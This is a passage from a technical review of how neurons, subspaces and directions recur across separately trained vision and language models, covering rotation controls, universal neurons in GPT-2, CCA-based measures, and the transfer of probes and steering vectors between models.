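counts as evidence about neurons. Anything the networks share in their subspaces or geometry survives the rotation and contributes to both terms. If the neurons were arbitrary axes, the excess would be close to zero on average. Shuffling the inputs is a weaker control, because it destroys the shared subspace along with the shared neurons. A study that used only shuffled inputs could mistake a common subspace for common neurons.

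Khosla and Williams applied the rotation gradually. They used fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the axes alone and $\alpha = 1$ rotates them fully, and computed the soft-matching score at each step. They first compared ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different design, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10.

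These networks therefore have privileged axes, meaning neuron directions that recur more than random ones would. Khosla and Williams suggest that activation functions such as ReLU cause this. But the soft-matching score is an average over a layer, so it could fall because every neuron has a slightly better partner than a random axis would, or because a few neurons have excellent partners and the rest have none.

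In large language models, the average effect is small. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports the same kind of test on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with ten random rotations for each condition. The original axes matched better than the rotated ones by an average of 0.003 to 0.045 across layers, depending on the type of sentence. The difference was statistically significant for eight types.

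Such a small average is compatible with a minority of neurons recurring strongly. If 3% of neurons exceeded the rotated baseline by 0.6 and the rest equaled it, the average excess would be 0.018.

The strength of matches also depends on the part of the model. Matches are weak in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median best absolute correlation of only 0.14 between the residual-stream coordinates of different language models.

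### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the rotation control to each neuron separately, which makes it possible to count the neurons that recur. They studied replications of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in two sizes with five random seeds each. They looked at neurons in the MLP layers, which apply an activation function to every neuron, and recorded their activity on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text collection.

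For each neuron in one model, Gurnee and colleagues found the best correlation with any neuron, in any layer, of each of the other four models. They then subtracted the best correlation with the rotated axes of the same model and averaged the four differences:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\big(x_i,\,y^{(m)}_j\big) - \max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\big(x_i,\,\tilde y^{(m)}_j\big)\Big).$$

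Here $y^{(m)}_j$ is a neuron in model $m$, and $\tilde y^{(m)}_j$ is an axis of the same model after multiplication by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

About 1.3% of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 model passed (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 model and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family. Size alone does not explain the small GPT-2 model's higher share, because Pythia-160M is about as large.

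These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who counted raw correlations above 0.5. A neuron whose best partners correlate with it at 0.85 would fail Gurnee and colleagues' test if rotated axes reached a correlation of 0.4. The models in each comparison also shared a design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues chose these favourable conditions to get a rough limit on how much universality to expect when models differ more.

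Universal neurons tended to have good partners in all four other models, usually at a similar depth. They also differed statistically from the rest. They were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, whereas other neurons' inputs varied roughly along a bell curve. After inspecting many of them, Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
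|---|---|
| Unigram | a particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | a single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | a property of the token before, such as a comma |
| Position | the position of a token in the text |
| Syntax | grammatical properties such as negation or the plural |
| Semantic | topics and contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada |

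Unigram neurons were the most common and occurred mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one alphabet neuron passed the threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that some neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050. A few change how confident the model is while leaving its ranking of the likely next tokens mostly unchanged.

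Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. At least 105 responded to the marker at the start of a text. Several duplicates can match the same neuron in another model, so the 1,253 universal neurons represent fewer than 1,253 distinct shared features.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. They used 5 million tokens and compared the models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which correspond to 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons depended on the threshold:

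| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share, a much larger effect than the additional training has. The figure of one to five percent therefore depends partly on the choice of 0.5 as the threshold.

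More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle of the network.

Nandan and colleagues also set these neurons' outputs to zero to test whether the models use them. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect of any single layer. But removing "all non-universal neurons" changed little. If that means every one of them, the models barely need about 94% of their MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Removing equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers would be a more convincing test.

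### Matches across architectures and sizes

Matching neurons across different architectures is harder because their layers need not correspond and their neurons' activity maps may have different resolutions. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search across all layers of eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. For each comparison, a generator produced 1,600 images, a second model processed them, and the researchers resized both models' activity maps to a common resolution. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five closest matches, then merged neurons that responded alike.

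The search typically yielded about 50 shared concepts for a given dataset and set of models, including object parts, contours and colours. The models had learned from class labels, captions or images alone, so the matches did not depend on one kind of training. But these examples do not show how common such neurons are.

A match can also mislead. In one example, two paired neurons appeared to detect dogs' tongues, but both were active on a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, where the tongue would normally be. Both may instead have been detecting the context in which tongues appear.

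Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter version of this method on language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's best match. To compare language models that divided text into different tokens, they averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models.

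The number of matches grew with the number of neurons $N$ roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match, already a minority, would fall by about 60%.

Dravid and colleagues found 97 matches between two Pythia-160M models with different seeds before training, and 5,192 after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The number fell to 2,905 after 10,000 steps and then settled at around 3,200. Many matches therefore existed long before the first checkpoint that Nandan and colleagues examined.

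At the end of training, 3,156 of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M, or 8.6%, had a match. That share is nearly seven times what Gurnee and colleagues found in a model of the same design. Differences in the criteria explain much of the gap. Mutual best matches need not reach any minimum correlation, and Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks and shuffled inputs as baselines. When they shuffled the inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, so most of the matches reflect shared responses. But neither baseline shows how many matches would remain if the axes were rotated.

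Dravid and colleagues' ablation experiment avoids the problem in Nandan and colleagues' comparison. They silenced the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in a GPT-2 model and, as a control, five random sets of 2,672 unmatched neurons with the same distribution over layers. Silencing the matched neurons harmed the model's predictions far more than silencing the unmatched ones.

Some matched neurons were also highly specific. One neuron in a larger Pythia model could pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection. This compares only two chosen neurons, but Dravid and colleagues also found that matched neurons were more selective on average in larger models, while unmatched ones were not.

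### What a missing match can mean

In the language models tested so far, a minority of MLP neurons recur well beyond what a rotated basis would produce, and matched neurons have an outsized effect on the output. The evidence supports fewer conclusions about the unmatched majority. These neurons may lack a match because they carry content that the other network lacks, but there are other possible explanations.

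A neuron may lack a match because several neurons in the other network carry the same content together, as in the groups that Li and colleagues found. It may also mix several features through superposition, and the mixture may differ between networks. Dravid and colleagues propose this explanation for most unmatched neurons. In their mathematical model, two neurons correlate at only 0.5 if the same feature accounts for half the variance of each and unrelated features account for the rest. Gurnee and colleagues' threshold would exclude this pair, even though both networks represent the feature.

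The choice of inputs can hide differences between neurons as well as similarities. Gurnee and colleagues found that few of the apparent duplicates within a model had nearly identical weights. One explanation they offer is that such neurons respond to the same common features but to different rare ones. Two neurons in different networks could likewise pass the test because they respond similarly to frequent words, while differing on inputs too rare to affect the correlation.

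Testing whether an unmatched neuron's content is missing from the other network requires checking whether any weighted sum of that network's neurons, not just a single neuron, reproduces its responses. Li and colleagues' linear map was an early attempt at this. It worked well in the first layer and moderately well in the second, but failed in the deeper layers, where most neurons also lacked a good single match.

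## Matching subspaces

Comparing weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons means comparing subspaces, but researchers use "shared subspace" for three different findings. Some compare the spans of two whole layers. Others look for small groups of neurons, one group in each network, that span the same space. More recent work finds low-dimensional subspaces of the weights, which describe a network's parameters and give no direct evidence about its activity.

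### Subspaces of weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, comparing only models with the same architecture. For each layer, they stacked the weights of many models, subtracted the mean and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. From about 500 vision transformers, a common type of image model, they extracted 16 directions per layer. They then used only these directions to rebuild all but the first and last layers of five other vision transformers. Accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%.

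Sharing a subspace of weights doesn't imply sharing a subspace of activity. For example, two networks might each take three numbers as input and have a single neuron, with weights (1, 0, 0) in one network and (0, 1, 0) in the other. Both weight vectors lie in the same plane, but one neuron copies the first number and the other copies the second, and the two numbers may be unrelated. The converse also fails, because reordering a layer's neurons changes its weights but not the span of its activity. Kaushik and colleagues themselves contrast their claim about parameters with earlier work on representations. Many of their models also inherited a common order of neurons from the same pretrained weights, although the researchers report a similar pattern in nine image classifiers trained from scratch.

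### SVCCA and the span of a layer

To compare whole layers, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, add a cleaning step to CCA. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, works as follows:

1. Record both layers' responses to the same inputs.
2. In each layer separately, find the directions of greatest variance by singular value decomposition, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
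3. Apply CCA to the directions that remain, which gives a list of correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$
4. Average the list, which has as many entries as the layer with fewer remaining directions.

SVCCA drops low-variance directions because CCA counts all directions equally, and trained layers have many directions with very little variance, which Raghu and colleagues regard as mostly noise. But stretching a layer can change which directions are kept, so some invertible linear maps change SVCCA's scores. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they compared layers before and after batch normalisation, which only shifts and rescales each neuron, and got scores slightly below 1.

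They also tested whether the shared directions matter for accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and applied SVCCA to a layer of 512 neurons. Keeping only the activity along the top 25 directions left accuracy almost unchanged. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, whether they were picked at random or for being the most active. The directions were also spread across neurons. Even the 100 neurons that best corresponded to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than the directions themselves.

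But this layer is close to the output, and the task has only ten classes. Any two accurate classifiers must share the directions that separate the classes, so the experiment is weak evidence about earlier layers. Raghu and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a residual network and found that the lower layers were noticeably similar and the higher ones less so.

### What a mean canonical correlation hides

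A mean of 0.5 could come from directions that all agree moderately, or from half that agree perfectly and half that don't agree at all. The mean also doesn't reflect what the larger layer contains beyond the smaller one. Raghu and colleagues describe a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that each include all 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful in the other. Comparing the small layer with either larger layer gives 50 perfect correlations, so the mean is 1 both times. If the noise is faint, the two larger layers differ in how many directions remain after the 99% cut, but the mean doesn't include that number.

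The mean correlation also doesn't reflect how much activity the matching directions carry. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end. Many of the correlations kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled ones soon drifted away from their earlier values. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were probably unnecessary noise, and that the plain mean therefore underestimates similarity.

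Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, replaces the mean with a weighted mean:

$$s_{\mathrm{PW}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the response pattern of the $i$-th canonical direction in one of the layers, scaled to length 1, $x_j$ is the response pattern of neuron $j$ in that layer, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, and one varies ten times as widely as the other. If a second network shares only the more variable neuron, the correlations are 1 and 0, and the weighted score is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it shares only the less variable one, the weighted score is about 0.09. The plain mean is 0.5 in both cases. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

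The choice of average also affected what Morcos and colleagues found. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, though still far from identical. Both averages showed this difference, but only the weighted one showed the networks with correct labels becoming more similar again in the last two layers.

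### Groups of neurons that span the same space

Two layers can have similar spans without any small group of neurons in one corresponding to a small group in the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a theory of such groups, which Li and colleagues had found by clustering. Take a group of neurons $S$ in one network and a group $T$ in the other. The two groups form an ε-approximate match if

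$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\ \mathrm{span}(T)\big) \le \varepsilon\lVert x\rVert \ \text{ for all } x \in S, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(y,\ \mathrm{span}(S)\big) \le \varepsilon\lVert y\rVert \ \text{ for all } y \in T.$$

Two groups of neurons match if weighted sums of the neurons in each group can reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error of at most ε times the length of that neuron's response vector. With ε = 0, the match is exact and the two groups span the same subspace. With ε = 0.5, the weighted sum may miss up to a quarter of the response vector's squared length.

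Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, the maximum match. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all the neurons in both layers and delete any that the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons available for reproducing the other layer's, so they repeat the check until every remaining neuron passes.

A simple match is one that is not a union of smaller matches. Every match is a union of simple ones, whose sizes show how small the matching groups of neurons can be. Networks A and B, the two with a dog neuron and a car neuron, have two simple matches, each with one neuron from each network. Networks A and C have only one, which contains all four neurons, because neither neuron in C can be reproduced from the dog neuron or the car neuron alone. Exact matches are easy to search if no neuron is a weighted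 sum of others in its layer, because each matched neuron then belongs to a unique smallest match. With approximate matches, a neuron can have several smallest matches.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts in each experiment, using the VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured the share of neurons in two corresponding layers that belonged to the maximum match. This share was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher in layers near the input, which they attribute to the shared images and the small number of parameters in each early filter. It was sometimes also higher in layers near the output, which they attribute to accurate networks having to produce similar outputs. Even in these layers, they found very few small simple matches.

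This result is much more negative than those of studies that compare whole layers, largely because a match requires each neuron to be reproduced almost completely. Suppose two layers each have 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and their subspaces share 90 dimensions and are otherwise unrelated. The mean canonical correlation is then 0.90. But if every neuron is spread evenly over its layer's 100 dimensions, a tenth of its squared length lies outside the shared part. The best weighted sum of the other layer's neurons therefore has a relative error of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. At a tolerance of 0.3, the procedure deletes every neuron, so the maximum match is empty.

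The definition also gives weakly active neurons as much weight as strongly active ones and has no equivalent of the 99% cut. It is strict for single neurons. Two zero-mean neurons with a correlation of 0.9 fail to match at any tolerance below 0.44, so many of the pairs that correlation studies count as good matches would not count under this definition.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks really learn different representations or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. Their results are good evidence that small groups of neurons rarely span the same space in these networks, but weak evidence against shared directions, since two layers could share many directions and still score zero.

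### Single dimensions that recur

A layer's overall score also doesn't show how many networks share a given direction. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, scored individual dimensions in four sets of vision networks:

| Set | Networks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different random starts | 20 | 36,596 |
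| Different architectures, same task | 19 | 149,743 |
| ResNet-50, different training tasks | 9 | 43,132 |
| ResNet-18, untrained | 20 | 9,413 |

The dimensions are the principal components of each layer, its uncorrelated directions in order of variance. To score a dimension, Chen and Bonner predicted its responses to 872 photographs from weighted sums of neurons across all sampled layers of another network. They fitted the weights on some of the photographs and correlated the predictions with the actual responses on the rest. A dimension's universality score is the median of these correlations over all the other networks.

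Scores ranged from 0 to 1 in every trained set. Most dimensions scored close to 0, but a small minority, found at all depths, scored very high. The later components carry very little of a layer's activity, so the many low scores do not mean that most activity is unique to one network. Components with more variance usually scored higher, though even some of the first ten scored low. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because photographs have regularities that survive random filters. A high score alone therefore does not show that networks learned the same thing.

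The comparison with brain data helps to separate learned dimensions from those that untrained networks share. Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs during functional MRI scans, which record activity across the brain. Chen and Bonner tried to predict each network dimension from activity in the visual cortex, as they had from other networks. In trained networks, the most universal dimensions were by far the easiest to predict from the brain, and almost no dimension was easy to predict from the brain but absent from other networks. The dimensions shared by untrained networks were much harder to predict from the brain.

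They then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain using RSA. The trained networks' scores rose slightly. A high RSA score between a network and the brain can thus depend on very few dimensions, and it provides little information about the hundreds of others.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which Bonner co-wrote, examines what distinguishes universal dimensions from model-specific ones. For each of 162 vision models, the researchers used the layer before the output to compute a table $S$ of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects. They approximated each table by $WW^\top$, where $W$ has no negative entries and each of its 50 columns gives the photographs' weights on one dimension. The universality score of a dimension is its average squared cosine similarity with its one-to-one partners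 in the other 161 models, corrected for the similarity that remains after shuffling the photographs. Because this method starts from similarities between photographs and requires one-to-one partners, its scores are not comparable with Chen and Bonner's.

The highest of the 8,100 scores was 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of what was attainable. Volunteers recruited online looked at the photographs with the greatest weights on 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a concept such as animals or food, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Interpretable dimensions specific to one model more often reflected visual properties such as colour or texture.

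Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were, and architecture had no significant effect. Among 23 networks with the same design and data, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted neural activity in macaques and human similarity judgements more accurately, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76.

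Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one, so it would be wrong to dismiss the model-specific dimensions as noise. Chen and Bonner's long tail of faint components may give the opposite impression because it includes directions that hardly affect similarities. The decomposition in the later study cannot recover features in superposition, so some dimensions that look uninterpretable may be mixtures of features.

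### Carrying directions from one model to another

If two models' representations agree up to a linear map, researchers can transfer a direction found in one model to the other, even if no neurons match. They fit the map using both models' activity on ordinary text. The direction may be a probe, a weighted sum of activity that indicates whether some property is present, or a steering vector, which is added to the activity to change the model's behaviour.

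The two need different rules. Let $P_{A\to B}$ be the matrix that maps activity in model A to activity in model B, and $P_{B\to A}$ the matrix for the reverse direction. A steering vector $v$ moves with the activity, while a probe $w$ in A has to read activity that comes from B:

$$v_B = v_A P_{A\to B}, \qquad w_B = w_A P_{B\to A}^\top.$$

If a neuron responds five times as strongly in B as in A, a steering vector converted from A to B must shift it five times as far, but a converted probe must give it a fifth of the weight. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that the rules for converting steering vectors and probes give the same vector if the map from A to B is a rotation.

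Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested both kinds of transfer between smaller and larger models of the same family. They used SVCCA to choose the layer in the larger model that best matched a given layer in the smaller one. They then fitted a linear map with an offset in each direction, adding a penalty for any failure of the two maps to undo each other.

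They checked the maps by using them to stitch the models together. GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77, where lower is better. The hybrid that started in the small model and finished in the medium one had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone. The corresponding hybrid of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, had a loss of 3.28. Both Gemma models do better alone (2.52 and 2.36), so a linear map captured only part of what the larger model's later layers use.

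Probes transferred well between two small Pythia models. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on mapped activity from the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model directly. Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make the Gemma models answer in another language, although the prompts don't ask for it. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language:

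| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Without steering, the share was 1% or less. In French, the larger model responded far better to the borrowed vector than to its own, so a model's own vector doesn't set an upper limit on how well steering can work. Languages that were common in OpenWebText, the web text used to fit the maps, tended to transfer better. The failures in Greek and Czech may therefore be due to too few examples for fitting the map, and they don't establish that the two models represent these languages differently.

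Other studies fit the map differently. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a map fitted to the models' output weights, which contain one vector for each token. The researchers used it to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, relied mainly on a nonlinear map. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that their results with linear maps and offsets were mixed or negative, and that they fitted their maps on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors.

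That overlap matters because a map can fit the directions it was trained on without capturing a general correspondence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers fit a rotation on one set of concepts and use it to steer with others. As a control, they fit a second rotation to randomly re-paired concepts.

A close overall fit also doesn't guarantee that a particular direction will transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that better alignment did not mean better probe transfer among six language models from four families. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. The map's outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's normalised activity. They inserted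 the mapped activity into the larger model while it answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. Adding a little of it made no clear difference, and replacing the model's own activity with it always harmed the answers. Cosine similarity depends mainly on strong directions, so a map can score 0.97 and still lose weak directions that the answer depends on. The smaller model may also have computed nothing useful to pass on.

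## Does agreement up to a linear map make neurons match?

Networks D and E have layers that agree exactly up to a rotation but share no neurons. However, D and E are only tables of responses, whereas a trained network has to compute something with its neurons. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, this removes the freedom to rotate, so if two networks' layers agree up to a linear map, their neurons must match too. If trained networks met those conditions, a high score from a permissive measure would be evidence for the strict claim.

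### Strict and loose scores for the same networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared the same pairs of networks using linear maps, rotations and permutations. They trained two copies of each of four convolutional image classifiers on ImageNet, from different random starts. For each layer, they took the central value of every channel and fitted each type of map from one copy's responses to the other's. They scored each fit by the correlation between fitted and actual responses, averaged over five splits of the images.

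Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, so stretching and shearing added little. Permutations scored lower, but usually higher than they did after a random rotation of one network's axes. The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores among each network's layers:

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Advantage of the original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
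| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The percentages in the last column must be relative to the rotated score, because a score that stays positive can't drop by 202%. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as the drop that rotation causes. The original axes therefore matched about three times as well as random ones in the most sensitive layer of ResNet18, but had almost no advantage in the least sensitive layer of ResNet50. The effect was smaller in networks trained on CIFAR-100, where it never exceeded 64%, and rotation slightly improved the match in at least one layer.

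The same analysis of brain scans gave a different pattern. Kapoor and colleagues compared the visual areas of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, voxel by voxel (a voxel is a small volume of tissue). Matching single voxels worked almost as well as the best rotation, while linear maps did clearly better than rotations. Each voxel pools the activity of very many neurons, so this is not evidence that single neurons match across people.

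Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report axes that are consistent between people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also say these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

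Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether such axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective that either rewarded or penalised a high soft-matching score with one layer of a reference network. The rewarded networks classified images more accurately than the penalised ones for every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because soft matching also falls when two networks differ in their subspaces or geometry. The penalty may therefore have driven the networks away from useful information as well as from useful axes.

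### Axes that matter but are not unique

A network might need particular kinds of axes even if more than one set would work well. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested separately whether the kind of axes matters and whether only one set works well.

They first asked whether a network could work with arbitrary axes. They took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its activation function. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the procedure layer by layer. If the network had no activation functions, the next layer could undo each rotation. In the real network, retraining did not restore the accuracy, and the error was about as large as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

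To test whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes, Brown and colleagues then trained pairs of ResNet20 classifiers at up to 32 times the standard width and measured how well each pair agreed under the best reordering of neurons. Agreement hardly changed with width. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks agreed better than two trained ones, which they take as evidence against convergence on a common set of neurons.

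Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, found lower scores in untrained networks on all three measures. The two studies used different datasets and designs. The untrained baseline is also a problem, since untrained layers may match well because their responses are simple functions of the image. That would raise the score for almost any choice of axes. The random-rotation control removes that contribution, and Khosla and Williams found that rotation lowers the match between ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The evidence therefore suggests that these networks have privileged axes, but not that every training run finds the same ones.

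Brown and colleagues also question whether successful weight averaging shows that two networks' neurons match. If researchers reorder one network's neurons to fit another's and then average their weights, the resulting network often performs well when the originals are wide. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also does less damage in wider networks without reordering, and even when one network has random weights. Wide networks tolerate noise better, so a successful average is weak evidence that their neurons correspond.

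### Agreement early in training and on unfamiliar images

Yamins and Nayebi formalise a theory based on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will be more alike. Kapoor and colleagues present their measurements during training as a challenge to this idea. Most of the agreement up to rotation appeared within the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. The same was true of networks trained without labels. In Pythia language models, agreement peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the agreement comes from shared inputs and architecture rather than from the final solution to the task.

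That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, enough to learn a good part of the task, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when within the epoch agreement arose. A rotation fitted by least squares also depends mostly on directions of high variance. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) followed the principal components of ResNet-50 through training and found that the strongest were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some weaker ones did not settle until the last epochs. The score could therefore level off while the networks were still learning much of what distinguishes a good solution from a mediocre one.

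Chen and Bonner also conclude that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural units of visual representation, because they found no clear division between early-developing and late-developing neurons. But the order in which directions develop inside one network doesn't determine which directions recur in another. Kapoor and colleagues' training curves don't show when individual neurons come to match, because the Procrustes measure they used ignores the choice of axes.

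Agreement also depends on the inputs. Kapoor and colleagues showed their ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Early layers agreed about as well as they had on ordinary photographs, but later layers agreed less. Their agreement was lowest on the sets that the networks classified least accurately.

### Why a kink forces neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi compare layers just before the activation function. Let $z(x)$ be the list of numbers that enter the activation function in one layer of the first network, and $z'(x)$ the corresponding list in the second. The layers are weakly aligned if

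$$z'(x) = T z(x) + c \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where the map is injective, meaning that it never sends two different patterns of activity to the same one. They are strongly aligned if every neuron in the first network has its own partner in the second, with

$$\big(Tz(x) + c\big)_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z_j(x), \qquad \alpha_j \neq 0.$$

The theorem applies only to neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron is used if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, its outgoing weights are not all zero, and no other neuron switches on at the same boundary. A neuron whose pre-activation is always positive acts as a linear function, and one whose pre-activation is always negative outputs only zero, so neither is needed as a nonlinear unit.

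Suppose that two layers on either side of a ReLU are both weakly aligned, and take a used neuron whose input is $a$. The proof then runs as follows:

1. ReLU is flat when $a$ is negative and has slope 1 when $a$ is positive. The next layer therefore has a kink, a sudden change of slope, at the inputs where $a = 0$.
2. An injective linear map can't turn a nonzero change of slope into zero. Since the next layers of the two networks are weakly aligned, the second network has a kink at the same inputs.
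3. The second network's next layer can have kinks only where one of its own neurons crosses zero. So one of those neurons must cross zero exactly where $a$ does.
4. Because the earlier layers are weakly aligned, that neuron's input is a linear function of the first network's, plus a constant. Two such functions with the same zero boundary are multiples of each other, so the neurons match up to a factor.

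Two layers can match up to a linear map before the activation function but not after it. Suppose the first network's neurons receive $a$ and $b$, and the second network's receive $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, so that their axes are 45 degrees apart. A linear map relates these inputs exactly. After the activation function, the first network's outputs have kinks along the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, while the second's have them along the two diagonals. A linear map can't move a kink from one line to another, so no linear map relates the outputs.

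The factor $\alpha_j$ may be negative, which makes this notion of a match looser than it sounds. Suppose the first network has three neurons with inputs $a$, $b$ and $-a-b$, the second has neurons with inputs $-a$, $-b$ and $a+b$, and both networks add up the three outputs. The sums are always equal, because

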